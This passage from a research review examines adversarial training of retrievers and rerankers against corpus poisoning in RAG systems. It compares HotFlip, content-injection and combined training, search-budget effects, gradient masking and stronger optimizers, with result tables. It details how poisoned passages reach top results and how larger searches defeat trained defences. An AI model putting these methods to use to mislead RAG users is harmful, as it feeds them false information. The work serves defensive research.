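Wu, Zeng and Ding then had GPT-4.1 reword the true continuations to keep their meaning but resemble the opening text as little as possible. One retriever and one reranker, tested only on questions they had previously answered correctly, got about 30% right. A drop was likely because the rewording deliberately removed the signal these models rely on, but its size suggests most of the earlier correct choices did not depend on the facts. Wu, Zeng and Ding call for training objectives that reward factual accuracy as well as similarity.

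RAGuard's triplet loss is one such objective, but a model can satisfy it in several ways:

- **It can memorise facts.** The model may learn that 1869 goes with the opening of the Suez Canal. With 300 false passages, it can learn only a few hundred facts this way, and they won't help with other questions.
- **It can detect signs of falsehood.** Some rewrites contain an internal contradiction or an abrupt extra sentence. Such signs could carry over to new subjects, but a careful attacker can avoid them.
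- **It can detect the rewriting style.** In every poisoned example, a language model rewrote the negative but not the correct passage. A retriever can lower the loss by giving worse scores to text that sounds like that language model.

Learning the style of the synthetic passages would be the least useful outcome, because attackers could avoid detection by using another model or writing by hand, while honest writers who use language models would have their pages ranked lower. A dense retriever may be prone to such shortcuts because it encodes each passage separately. It can't compare two versions of a fact, so it has to represent any sign of poison in the passage's vector.

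Kumar and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to separate correct passages from poisoned ones by their text alone, which gives some idea of how visible these signs are. On Natural Questions, about 85% of the passages it flagged were poisoned, but it found only about 23% of the poisoned passages. On the medical corpus, it found nearly half, with more false alarms. The text therefore contains some usable signs, but the low detection rate on Natural Questions makes it less likely that a retriever could reject the rewrites there by style alone. This may help explain why the training had so little effect.

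Such signs also tend not to carry over to other attacks. Tamber and Lin cite earlier work in which classifiers detected only the manipulations they were trained on. A retriever that learns the signs of three types of rewrite could have the same weakness.

A developer could test for the style shortcut by having the language model that wrote the false passages also write accurate paraphrases of the correct ones. If the trained retriever ranked these paraphrases as low as the false versions, it would have learned to recognise the rewriting. The paraphrases could also be added to training as relevant passages, so that style would no longer separate true versions from false ones. Kumar and colleagues report no such test, and Tamber and colleagues used paraphrases only to keep a passage's score steady.

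Kumar and colleagues accept that their retriever may have overfitted to the training poisons, and they don't claim that it works in other domains. In response, they varied the rewrites instead of filling in fixed templates, and they added a filter after the retriever as a second defence. The filter generates the answer once with all the retrieved passages and again with each one left out. It then removes the passage whose absence most changes the answer or makes the language model more certain.

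Neither measure solves the problem. The poisons contain different kinds of errors, but they all come from language-model rewriting and may share its style. The filter reduced the attack success rate to zero in every completed test, with both the poison-trained and the clean-trained retriever, so poisoned negatives added no measurable protection once the filter was in place. The filter can fail when two retrieved passages make the same false claim, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. A retriever that kept both out would help in that case, but Kumar and colleagues had not yet tested attacks with several cooperating passages.

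### Ranking altered documents above irrelevant ones

Training with ordinary negatives treats a false but relevant passage the same as an irrelevant one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised dense retrieval with conterfactual contrastive learning*, instead gave altered documents an intermediate rank. They replaced 5% of the words in a relevant document $d^+$ to produce an attacked version, $d_{\text{adv}}$, and removed the passage that contributed most to its relevance to produce another version, $d^*$. The retriever should rank $d^+$ first, then $d_{\text{adv}}$, then $d^*$, and ordinary negatives last.

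The loss for the attacked document has two terms:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\log\frac{e^{f(q,d^+)}}{e^{f(q,d^+)}+e^{f(q,d_{\text{adv}})}} - \log\frac{e^{f(q,d_{\text{adv}})}}{e^{f(q,d_{\text{adv}})}+e^{f(q,d^*)}}$$

Here $f$ is the retriever's score. One term pushes the attacked document's score below the original's, and the other keeps it above the score of the version without the key passage. If the original scores 3 and the version without the key passage scores 1, the loss is lowest when the attacked document scores 2, halfway between them. Further terms keep $d^*$ above the ordinary negatives.

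This method avoids training a model to reject every relevant document that has a few changed words. According to Chen and colleagues, it teaches the model which parts of a relevant document matter, whereas hard-negative mining mainly improves overall retrieval.

Their results suggest that the intermediate rank matters. They measured how well a dense retriever could find the most relevant passage within a document after an attack. Without special training, its MRR@10 fell by 8.3% under synonym substitution.

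| Additional training | Fall in MRR@10 under synonym substitution |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| Shortened documents ranked below the original | 9.0% |
| The same, with $d^*$ also ranked above ordinary negatives | 7.7% |
| Attacked documents given an intermediate rank | 7.1% |
| All of these | 6.2% |

Training the retriever to rank shortened documents lower, without also training it to keep them above ordinary negatives, made it slightly more vulnerable. The shortened documents contained no false claims, so the result may not apply directly to RAGuard. But it is a reason to be careful with losses that treat every altered relevant passage as a negative.

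Chen and colleagues also measured how much attacks damaged the ranking of whole documents. Under synonym substitution, MRR@10 fell by 12.3% with their method, 12.8% with PIAT and 15.8% with ordinary adversarial training. Under MCARA, an attack designed for dense retrievers, it fell by 14.8% with PIAT and 16.1% with their method. They give no figure for an undefended retriever in this comparison, so readers can't tell from it how much damage any of the methods prevented. Ranking on clean documents was practically unchanged, with MRR@10 rising from 0.277 to 0.280.

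An intermediate rank is more appropriate for a relevant document with harmless edits than for a deliberately false passage. If a false passage outranks all the irrelevant ones, a RAG system may well pass it to the language model along with the correct passage, and the model would then have to choose between them.

### Gradient-optimized passages as negatives

RAGuard does not optimize its rewrites against the retriever, so its training has no inner maximization. It trains the model on a fixed set of falsehoods instead of the worst passages an attacker could find. Gradient-optimized negatives would come closer to the min-max formula.

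Li and colleagues proposed training on HotFlip passages but did not test the idea. Kumar and colleagues also suggest adding gradient-optimized passages to their training data, along with rewrites containing hidden trigger words. These suggestions are untested too, as are their recommendations to mix several subject areas and retrain as new attacks appear.

The closest completed experiment is the small trial by Li, Lupart and colleagues, in which training SimLM with poisoned negatives only slightly reduced the success of their own attack. Tamber and colleagues later wrote that they knew of no work that trained retrievers or rerankers specifically to resist attacks like HotFlip. The SimLM trial doesn't contradict this, because it used a different kind of attack. Tamber and colleagues' own HotFlip training doesn't use complete poisoned passages as negatives.

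Optimized passages largely avoid the conflict between relevance and truth, because most are nonsense and a retriever should rank them low whatever they seem to claim. Some may still answer the query, though. Li, Lupart and colleagues asked three search experts whether 30 passages from their attack did so, and the experts said no in 90% of cases, compared with 87% for HotFlip passages. If training passages were similar, roughly one in ten might still contain an answer, and the contrastive loss would wrongly lower its score. A developer could have a language model find and discard such passages.

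A retriever trained only on nonsensical HotFlip passages might learn the easy shortcut of rejecting very unlikely strings of words, and still accept more fluent poisoned passages, such as those from the attack by Li, Lupart and colleagues. It could also rank lists, tables and computer code lower if they resembled those strings.

Li, Lupart and colleagues suggest generating the negatives in advance, but complete passages can lose their effect as the model's weights change, just as single HotFlip replacements can. A developer could regenerate the passages at intervals, as some hard-negative methods refresh their mined passages.

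An attacker can combine a fluent false passage with text added to raise its retrieval score. Tamber and Lin describe attacks on RAG systems that place the query in front of a false passage, or use HotFlip when the attacker has the model's weights. Training on such passages as negatives could teach the retriever to discount the added text without having to judge the claim, but a false passage that ranks well without such additions would still be retrieved.

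## How much each training method lowers attack success

The methods described so far come from separate studies with different models and attacks, so nobody can rank them by their published results. Tamber and colleagues come closest to a common test. They trained versions of one retriever and one reranker with PGD, four kinds of altered text, and a combination of methods, then attacked every version in the same five ways. They did not test PIAT or training with complete poisoned passages as negatives.

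### Two models and five attacks

The retriever was E5, a BERT-based model with about 110 million parameters, and it searched all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages. The reranker was Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters, and it reordered the top 100 passages from the retriever without adversarial training. The queries came from TREC DL 2019 and 2020, where human assessors graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

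| Attack | Passages attacked | Success means |
|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | Three grade-0 passages per query, up to 512 edits each | The passage ranks first |
| HotFlip | The same | The passage ranks first |
| Contextual replacements | The same | The passage ranks first |
| Inserted sentence | Every grade-3 passage, one insertion each | The passage scores higher than its original |
| Inserted query | Every grade-0 passage, one insertion each | The passage ranks first |

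The first three attacks search for effective edits. Their published success rates correspond to 291 attempts, three for each of 97 queries, so each attempt changes a rate by about a third of a percentage point. Attempts on the same query are not independent, and a difference of two or three points may mean little. The insertion attacks don't search, but they cover many more passages.

The two results tables below give each attack's success rate in percent. For the three search-based attacks, the average number of edits follows in brackets, with a failed attempt counted as 512 edits. All the trained models use the medium settings, which Tamber and colleagues chose partly for ordinary ranking quality.

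### Results for the retriever

| Training | Character and word edits | HotFlip | Contextual replacements | Inserted sentence | Inserted query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99.7 (62.7) | 100 (16.2) | 100 (33.9) | 31.2 | 4.31 |
| Character and word edits | 94.8 (161) | 100 (20.3) | 100 (38.5) | 29.5 | 3.48 |
| HotFlip | 99.7 (66.4) | 100 (18.4) | 100 (35.2) | 30.2 | 3.74 |
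| PGD (one step) | 98.6 (80.2) | 100 (17.4) | 100 (36.2) | 28.2 | 3.99 |
| Content injection | 99.3 (63.8) | 100 (16.0) | 100 (33.9) | 10.2 | 1.70 |
| Paraphrase | 99.7 (62.0) | 100 (16.1) | 100 (34.1) | 29.6 | 3.88 |
| Combined | 93.5 (163) | 100 (24.2) | 100 (44.0) | 10.4 | 1.28 |

HotFlip succeeded in every attempt against every version in the table. Combined training only raised the average number of edits from 16.2 to 24.2, which in a 75-token passage means replacing about a third of the text instead of about a fifth. The additional edits require little computation, but they garble the passage more, which may make it easier for a filter or a reader to detect.

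Combined training was more useful against inserted text. It cut the attack success rate by about two thirds, from 31.2% to 10.4% for inserted sentences and from 4.31% to 1.28% for inserted queries. Training on content injection alone worked equally well against sentences and slightly worse against queries.

Training on character and word edits alone protected against HotFlip better than HotFlip training did, raising the number of edits the attack needed to 20.3, compared with 18.4. With the strongest penalty for character and word edits, HotFlip needed 24.3 edits, about as many as against the combined model, and the success rate of character and word edits fell to 78.0%. That version still resisted inserted sentences poorly, and they succeeded 27.3% of the time.

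Tamber and colleagues report combined training only at medium strength for the retriever and the reranker. They trained a stronger combined version only of a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, so the retriever and reranker figures don't show the most protection that combined training could give.

### Results for the reranker

| Training | Character and word edits | HotFlip | Contextual replacements | Inserted sentence | Inserted query |
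|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.2 (122) | 97.9 (61.8) | 93.8 (87.6) | 21.1 | 3.08 |
| Character and word edits | 75.6 (270) | 95.2 (106) | 90.7 (115) | 23.0 | 3.05 |
| HotFlip | 85.2 (202) | 88.3 (178) | 91.4 (111) | 21.8 | 2.96 |
| PGD (one step) | 91.1 (168) | 97.6 (76.2) | 94.9 (90.9) | 20.1 | 3.29 |
| Content injection | 96.2 (112) | 100 (52.4) | 95.9 (82.5) | 0.20 | 0.03 |
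| Paraphrase | 95.9 (114) | 98.3 (55.4) | 94.5 (87.5) | 21.1 | 2.57 |
| Combined | 80.8 (273) | 94.5 (151) | 92.4 (116) | 0.32 | 0.03 |

HotFlip training lowered HotFlip's success rate from 97.9% to 88.3%, or 28 fewer successes in 291 attempts. The average number of edits nearly tripled, partly because each failure counts as 512. Successful attacks took about 134 edits, compared with 52 before training. Combined training lowered the success rate less, to 94.5%, perhaps because it applies each kind of altered text to only about a third of the passages.

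The strongest training on character and word edits cut the success rate of one search-based attack from 94.2% to 30.2%, the largest drop for any such attack. HotFlip still succeeded 92.1% of the time against the same model.

These results look weaker than those for PIAT, but they don't show which training method is better because the two tests used different attacks and different criteria for success. In the PIAT test, the attacker could use only synonyms, and any rise in rank counted as success. HotFlip can use any token but has to reach first place.

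Training on content injection reduced the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 0.20% and that of inserted queries from 3.08% to 0.03%. However, a sentence insertion counts as a failed attack even if the altered passage scores just below its original, so the passage may still rank near the top.

Tamber and Lin tested four other rerankers without adversarial training. Passages with a random sentence added at the end ranked first in 1.4% to 16.7% of trials but reached the top five in 88.0% to 97.3%. Tamber and colleagues give no top-five rate for their trained reranker, so many altered passages might still reach its top five.

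The tests also treat the retriever and the reranker separately. An attacker facing both would need one passage that gets onto the retriever's short list and then ranks highly in the reranker's output. Edits that work on one model may not work on the other, so the success rate against the whole pipeline could be lower than the rate in either table.

### Transfer between attack families

A developer can't train on every attack, so it matters whether training on one protects against others. Tamber and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which shows how consistently robustness rises as training gets stronger. They trained each method at three strengths and treated the model without adversarial training as strength zero. With four models and no ties, the formula is

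$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad n = 4$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank by training strength and its rank by robustness. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Inserted sentences succeeded against the reranker at rates of 21.1%, 28.9%, 23.0% and 23.4% as training on character and word edits went from none to strong. Ranked from most to least robust, these models come first, fourth, second and third. If robustness always fell as training got stronger, they would rank first to fourth. The squared differences between the two rankings are 0, 4, 1 and 1, so the rank correlation between training strength and attack success is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The published value is 0.32 because it was calculated from results for individual queries instead of these averages.

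The next table gives the published correlations, first for the retriever and then for the reranker. The signs for inserted text are reversed so that a positive number always means stronger training went with more robustness.

| Attack | Trained on character and word edits | Trained on HotFlip | Trained with PGD | Trained on content injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.37 / 0.59 | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.07 / −0.20 |
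| HotFlip | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.15 / −0.06 |
| Contextual replacements | 0.68 / 0.53 | 0.39 / 0.27 | 0.47 / 0.23 | 0.12 / 0.03 |
| Inserted sentence | 0.28 / −0.32 | 0.10 / −0.05 | 0.58 / 0.17 | 0.96 / 0.76 |
| Inserted query | 0.31 / −0.03 | 0.28 / 0.12 | 0.06 / −0.20 | 0.58 / 0.48 |

Training on any kind of edit helped against other kinds. It did little against inserted text and may have made the reranker slightly easier to deceive with inserted sentences. Training on content injection barely changed the retriever's resistance to edits and slightly weakened the reranker's. HotFlip needed 52.4 edits against the injection-trained reranker and 61.8 against the one without adversarial training. It succeeded in all 291 attempts against the injection-trained reranker, up from 285.

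Character and word edits produce misspelled or repeated words, and training on them makes the model less responsive to such text. This training helps little against an inserted advertisement, because the advertisement is correctly spelled. Training on inserted sentences doesn't teach the model to ignore a single odd token in an otherwise normal passage.

A correlation doesn't show the size of an effect. In the retriever, stronger PGD training correlated fairly consistently with better resistance to inserted sentences (0.58), but the attack's success rate fell only from 31.2% to 27.0% at the largest radius. In the reranker, the strength of content-injection training had a correlation of only 0.48 with resistance to inserted queries, although the training almost eliminated that attack. Most of the drop occurred at the weakest setting, so stronger training had little left to improve.

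Contextual replacements are the best test of how well training transfers to an unfamiliar attack, because none of the training methods uses them. Combined training slowed these attacks but prevented almost none of them. They still always succeeded against the retriever, and their success rate against the reranker fell from 93.8% to 92.4%.

Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, found that protection carried over unevenly to new attacks in another kind of scoring model, which reads a text and assigns a probability to each of several labelled options. They fine-tuned the model on inputs with added instructions, option names, character noise and irrelevant text, then tested it on other types of attack. New kinds of inserted sentences succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 33% against a second model fine-tuned on the same number of unaltered examples. New character tricks still changed 20% of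 correct answers, compared with 25% for the second model.

That model classifies texts instead of ranking them, and its test data were synthetic. Still, the result suggests that transfer can vary even within a family of attacks. A model trained on misspellings may not resist attacks that use invisible characters or look-alike letters from another alphabet. Tamber and colleagues did not test either one.

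### Why the reranker may gain more

Combined training protected the reranker more than the retriever against most attacks. After training, HotFlip needed 2.4 times as many edits as before against the reranker and 1.5 times as many against the retriever. The success rate of inserted sentences fell by a factor of 66 for the reranker and 3 for the retriever. No experiment has isolated the cause, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

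The reranker may benefit from processing the query and the passage together. It can learn that an inserted copy of the query doesn't fit the surrounding text, or that an advertisement is unrelated to the query. The retriever has to compute the passage's vector before it receives the query, so it can't identify which words an attacker added to match that query.

Gupta (2026), in *NONSENSE*, offers indirect support. The attack starts with 256 characters of filler and changes one character at a time, keeping a change only if it moves the string's vector closer to the query's. It rejects any string containing a query word of three or more letters. Against a later version of E5, the strings outscored the best relevant passage for 91.7% to 99.2% of queries on seven datasets after 50,000 proposed changes. ColBERTv2, which keeps a separate vector for each token and compares these with the query's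 tokens, resisted better, with relevant passages scoring higher on average than the attack strings on five of the seven datasets.

But reading the query and passage together doesn't protect a model by itself. In Tamber and Lin's tests, random passages that began with one copy of the query ranked first in 1.9% to 13.0% of trials with rerankers and 0.0% to 6.8% with retrievers. With three copies, the ranges were 15.7% to 29.3% and 12.0% to 20.4%. The attacker's task was easier with rerankers because each altered passage competed with only 100 others, but the results provide no evidence that rerankers resist this attack without special training. At most, reading the two texts together may help a model learn from such training.

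Model size is another possible cause, since the reranker has more than five times as many parameters. Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that, on several classification tasks, larger language models were not consistently more robust without safety training but needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training. This pattern would fit the reranker's results if ranking models behave like classifiers.

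Evidence is mixed on whether larger search models resist attacks better without adversarial training. In *SilentRetrieval*, a poisoned passage reached the top ten for 73.2% of queries with a small reranker, 68.9% with a deeper version of it and 68.4% with a larger model of another type. However, Tamber and Lin found no consistent advantage for larger retrievers or rerankers. Tamber and colleagues tested HotFlip on three sizes of the same reward model, and it succeeded 86.3% of the time with one billion parameters, 68.3% with three billion and 88.0% with eight billion.

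The simplest explanation may be that the reranker received a stronger penalty than the retriever, when the retriever's weights are converted to the scale of the contrastive loss. The table lists the weights and how much each method helped against the attack it imitates, at medium strength.

| Training | Retriever's weight, converted | Reranker's weight | Effect on the retriever | Effect on the reranker |
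|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | 6.6 | 2 | 2.6 times as many edits | 2.2 times as many edits |
| HotFlip | 0.05 | 2 | 1.1 times as many edits | 2.9 times as many edits |
| Content injection (sentences) | 0.10 | 32 | Success rate divided by 3 | Success rate divided by about 100 |

The model with the larger weight gained more in every row. The retriever gained more than the reranker from training on character and word edits, which neither the reranker's size nor its access to the query would predict. The comparison is rough, because the cap of 512 edits makes the reranker's gains look smaller than they are and the conversion assumes that the penalty uses the cosine before division by the temperature. The weights would also explain why the retriever resisted HotFlip better after training on character and word edits than after HotFlip training.

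The retriever was still improving at the highest weights tested. Each fourfold increase in the weight for content injection roughly halved the success rate of inserted sentences, from 18.1% to 10.2% to 4.48%. If that trend continued, the rate would be about 0.7% at the reranker's lowest weight, where the reranker's rate was 0.48%.

Such an extrapolation could easily fail, and higher weights might damage ordinary search. A developer could test this by training the retriever on HotFlip with a weight of about 20,000, which would match the reranker's weight on the scale of the contrastive loss. If the retriever gained as much as the reranker, the difference in architecture would matter less than it seems.

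### Effects on ranking quality

Combined training slightly improved ordinary search. Average NDCG@10 across 12 test sets rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker. The retriever improved on eight sets and the reranker on ten. Nearly half of the retriever's average gain came from one set, Climate-FEVER. The retriever's scores fell by about a point each on FiQA and on SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

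PGD probably contributes much of the improvement, since PGD training alone raised the averages to 58.1 and 62.2. Training on content injection left the retriever's average unchanged at medium strength, and HotFlip training lowered it by 0.2.

Stronger training can make a retriever worse at particular kinds of search. The strongest HotFlip training lowered the retriever's score on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from more than one passage, from 69.7 to 66.5. This drop is smaller than the nine points lost on Natural Questions with PGD training at the largest radius, but HotFlip still defeated the retriever every time, after 21.8 edits instead of 16.2. Because the average can hide such losses, it helps to check results on the type of query the retriever will handle.

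### Passages built for unseen queries

Tamber and colleagues tested each passage only on the query it was built for. They did not test the form of corpus poisoning that Zhong and colleagues introduced, so their results don't show how many unseen queries would retrieve a poisoned passage after adversarial training.

Adversarial training might protect better against a passage aimed at hundreds of queries than against one aimed at a single query. A passage that has to be close to hundreds of queries has less room for improvement, so slightly reducing what each edit gains could keep it out of the top 20. The protection might also be smaller, because the attack by Zhong and colleagues runs for 5,000 steps on a passage that doesn't need to make sense, and needing eight more edits would hardly hinder it.

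No later study seems to have settled the question. Li and colleagues tested retrievers built from large language models in the right way, optimizing passages on training queries and counting how often at least one reached the top 20 for separate test queries. But they compared existing retrievers and did not examine what adversarial training adds. The tests by Kumar and colleagues don't settle it either, because their poisoned passages were rewrites of individual correct passages.

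*TROPT* (2026) presents a software framework for optimizing text. Its developers appended optimized text to ten passages with malicious content and added them to the MS MARCO corpus. These ten were enough to reach the top results for most of a set of queries about Harry Potter. One version of the attack used only the access that a commercial embedding service gives its customers, so an attacker may not need the model's weights.

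Research on complete RAG systems may deliberately leave out adversarially trained retrievers. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which proposes a layered defence, uses an ordinary retriever because an adversarially trained one would make the attack harder and obscure what the other layers contribute. It also assumes that most operators download a general-purpose model. This choice is reasonable for testing the other layers, but it leaves the effect of adversarially training the retriever unmeasured.

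The missing experiment should be fairly easy to run, since Tamber and colleagues released their code and models. A researcher could optimize 50 passages on the Natural Questions training queries against the retrievers with and without combined training, insert them into the corpus, and compare how many test queries have at least one of these passages in their top 20 results.

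## Whether trained models resist attacks stronger than those used in training

A defence can look strong because the attacker in the test stopped searching too early. To measure how much this matters, Tamber and colleagues attacked two versions of their retriever, one without adversarial training and one with their strongest training on character and word edits. The attacks also used character and word edits, first with a small search budget and then with a larger one.

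### The search-budget experiment

The attack was a beam search, which keeps several partly edited passages, called beams, and edits each one further at every step. The smaller search kept 8 beams, tried 8 edits on each and ran for up to 128 steps, so it could score 8 × 8 × 128 = 8,192 candidates for one passage. The larger search used 16 beams, 16 edits per beam and 512 steps, which allowed 131,072 candidates, 16 times as many. An attack succeeded if an irrelevant passage ranked first for its query.

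| Search | Success without adversarial training | Success after strong training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (8,192 candidates) | 72.16% | 9.28% | 87% |
| Larger (131,072 candidates) | 99.66% | 78.01% | 22% |

The larger search raised the number of successful attacks on the trained retriever from 27 to 227 out of 291 attempts. Tamber and colleagues call the smaller search "standard", and researchers who used only that setting could have reported that training stopped nearly every attack.

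The table also shows that the larger search succeeded against the trained retriever about as often (78%) as the smaller search did against the untrained one (72%). To succeed 72% of the time with character and word edits, an attacker therefore needed somewhat less than 16 times as many candidates after training as before.

The two searches differ in three settings, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The step limit was probably important, because successful attacks on the trained retriever took about 193 edits on average under the larger search, and the smaller search stopped at 128. The 193 figure is calculated from the published mean by removing the failures, which count as 512 edits each. Successful attacks on the untrained retriever took about 61 edits, well within both limits.

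### Why a long search overcomes one-edit training

The training attack makes a single edit to each passage, while the attacker in the test can combine hundreds. Let $p_0$ be the original passage and $p_k$ the passage after $k$ edits. The attacker's total gain is the sum of the gains from each edit:

$$s(q,p_K) - s(q,p_0) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[s(q,p_k) - s(q,p_{k-1})\big]$$

The training penalty applies only to the first term of this sum, and only for the edit that the training attack selected. The attacker succeeds when the whole sum exceeds the gap between the irrelevant passage and the top result.

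Suppose that gap is 0.24 in cosine similarity and each edit gains 0.004 against the untrained retriever, so the attacker needs 60 edits. If training reduces the gain per edit to 0.00125, the attacker needs 192. A search limited to 128 edits then gains only 0.16 and always fails, while one that allows up to 512 always succeeds. The gains are invented, but the edit counts are close to the measured averages of 61 and 193. A threefold reduction in gain per edit can therefore look like a complete defence or none, depending on how many edits the search allows.

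Small gains survive training partly because the penalty is proportional to the square of the gain. At the strongest weight, 262,144, the penalty is 4.2 for a gain of 0.004 and 0.41 for a gain of 0.00125. The attacker's gain has fallen to about a third, but the penalty has fallen to about a tenth, so training does less and less to reduce the small gains that remain, and the attacker can add these up.

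The attacker also chooses among many edits, while character training makes one at random. Suppose one edit in 100 raises the score noticeably. Character training would then find such an edit for 1% of passages. If the candidates are independent, a step of the smaller search, which tests 64 edits, has a 47% chance of including at least one that does, and a step of the larger search, which tests 256, has a 92% chance.

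One-edit training also protects against attacks that use more than one edit, because the average attack became three times as long after training. The model seems to become less sensitive to misspelled and repeated words in general. This is less certain for a passage with 100 edits, which is unlike anything in the training data. A developer could apply some training edits to passages that already contain many edits, so that the penalty also covers later steps in the attacker's search, but Tamber and colleagues report no such training.

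### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a trained model resists HotFlip because its gradient has become a poor predictor of which edits will do harm, even though harmful edits still work. In an extreme case, a retriever might round every score to the nearest 0.05. Its gradient would be zero almost everywhere, so HotFlip could not use it to choose edits, but the model's vectors would be as easy to exploit as before. An attacker could optimize a passage against the unrounded scores and then submit it to the rounded system.

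HotFlip training could accidentally produce a milder form of gradient masking. The penalty depends on the token that HotFlip selects, so the model can reduce it either by making harmful replacements less effective, as the developer intends, or by changing its gradient so that HotFlip selects a harmless token. In the second case, an attacker who tries replacements without using the gradient can still find the harmful ones.

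Several results would suggest masking:

- An attack without gradients needs fewer edits than a gradient-guided attack that may make the same changes.
- Passages optimized against the untrained model fool the trained model more often than passages optimized against the trained model itself.
- The success rate stops rising as the search budget grows, although the attacker may rewrite the whole passage.

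The only published evidence for these retrievers and rerankers concerns the first of these signs. The table gives the average number of edits that each attack in Tamber and colleagues' study needed, counting a failure as 512 edits. HotFlip is the only one of these attacks that uses the gradient.

| Model and training | HotFlip | Contextual replacements | Character and word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
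| Retriever, none | 16.2 | 33.9 | 62.7 |
| Retriever, strongest character training | 24.3 | 46.2 | 263 |
| Retriever, strongest HotFlip training | 21.8 | 38.8 | 75.9 |
| Reranker, none | 61.8 | 87.6 | 122 |
| Reranker, strongest character training | 168 | 138 | 450 |
| Reranker, strongest HotFlip training | 188 | 107 | 204 |

HotFlip remained the fastest attack on the retriever after both kinds of training. This is evidence against gradient masking in the retriever, because HotFlip, which uses the gradient, would probably no longer have been the fastest if the gradient had become useless.

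The reranker results are harder to interpret. Before training, HotFlip needed fewer edits than contextual replacements, but after either kind of training it needed more. Gradient masking could explain the reversal, but the reranker could also have learned to discount tokens that don't fit their surroundings. HotFlip inserts such tokens and contextual replacement doesn't, so the reranker would resist HotFlip more even if its gradient were still informative. The second explanation seems likelier because the reversal also appears after character training, which never uses the gradient and so creates no direct pressure to distort it.

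A cleaner test would compare two attacks that differ only in whether they use the gradient. *TROPT* includes an optimizer called PAL and a variant, RAL, that replaces the gradient with random numbers. In a comparison of 14 optimizers on four open chat models, PAL had an average rank of about 3 and RAL about 5, where lower is better. RAL did nearly as well as GCG, a widely used gradient-guided attack with an average rank of about 4.5. A small gap between gradient-guided and gradient-free attacks is therefore normal and doesn't indicate gradient masking. A researcher could run PAL and RAL on a reranker before and after adversarial training to see whether PAL's advantage disappears.

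Researchers can also check the gradient directly. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the gradient's ranking of replacement tokens with the tokens' true effects. The gradient identified the best token 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. If these figures were much lower after adversarial training, gradient masking would be a likely cause.

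### Stronger optimizers than HotFlip

Adversarially trained retrievers have been tested against HotFlip or gradient-free attacks, but newer optimizers are more effective. The studies below attacked models without adversarial training. They show how strong the attacks on a trained model could be, but they do not show that adversarial training fails.

HotFlip usually picks each position at random, so it may return to one where it has already found no improvement. Su and colleagues developed approximate greedy gradient descent, which uses the gradient to compare replacements across the whole passage. They tested both methods with 30-token passages, 2,000 steps and 150 candidates per step. A single passage from the new method reached the top 20 for 80.92% of unseen Natural Questions queries on the retriever ANCE, 15.24 percentage points more than HotFlip. On MS MARCO, the difference was 17.44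 points.

Two attackers with the same search budget can therefore have quite different success rates, so a study that reports only the number of candidates hasn't fully described its attacker. (The published rate for the new method on MS MARCO, 65.68%, is identical to the rate implied for HotFlip on Natural Questions, so one figure may be a copying error.)

Absolute attack success rates depend heavily on corpus size, because a poisoned passage in a small corpus has far fewer genuine passages to outrank. Su and colleagues searched a random sample of 10,000 passages to make datasets comparable. Zhong and colleagues searched the full Natural Questions corpus, where one HotFlip passage reached ANCE's top 20 for only 1.0% of queries, even though their passages were longer and they ran HotFlip for more steps.

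*TROPT* provides the broadest comparison of optimizers. Its main test gave each optimizer the same compute limit and measured how well it could make chat models begin a forbidden answer. HotFlip came last, significantly behind each of the other 13. The ranking was nearly the same (correlation 0.94) when the researchers repeated the comparison on corpus poisoning against four embedding models. They note that research on corpus poisoning still mostly relies on weaker methods, even though attacks on chat models solve the same optimization problem.

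That comparison used a reproduction of the original HotFlip attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues. Tamber and colleagues combine HotFlip with a beam search, which probably makes their version stronger. A better optimizer might well still need fewer than the 24 edits that HotFlip needed against their most resistant retrievers.

The Harry Potter trial in *TROPT* used the GASLITE optimizer on E5-base-v2, a relative of the retriever that Tamber and colleagues trained. The researchers attacked an OpenAI embedding model, whose weights are not public, with a random search, which needs no gradient. The poisoned passages reached the top ten for most unseen queries on both models. *TROPT* describes these trials as small proofs of concept. They covered one subject, and queries about a single subject are easier to target together than the varied questions in Natural Questions because their vectors are similar.

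### Poisoning retrievers built on large language models

Retrievers vary widely in their resistance to poisoning even without adversarial training. In a 2026 study of retrievers built on large language models, Li and colleagues used HotFlip to optimize either 10 or 50 passages of 50 tokens each on training queries. The table shows the average top-20 attack success rates (%) on separate test queries over five runs, first with 10 passages and then with 50. It includes two older encoder models, Contriever and BGE-M3, for comparison.

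| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78.8 / 94.8 | 49.0 / 89.3 | 94.4 / 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3 / 21.2 | 0.6 / 6.1 | 22.7 / 55.0 |
| Linq | 4.5 / 14.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 15.6 / 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 5.4 / 11.9 | 5.4 / 10.1 | 8.7 / 24.1 |
| DIVER | 10.6 / 20.7 | 5.6 / 8.4 | 3.7 / 13.5 |
| Qwen3 | 1.3 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 0.8 / 3.8 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.7 |
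| GTE | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

An attack's budget also includes the number of passages, which affects the result as much as the number of edits does. The attack on Linq succeeded for 15.6% of HotpotQA queries with 10 passages and 43.8% with 50. The dataset matters too, since the same 50-passage attack almost never worked against Linq on MS MARCO.

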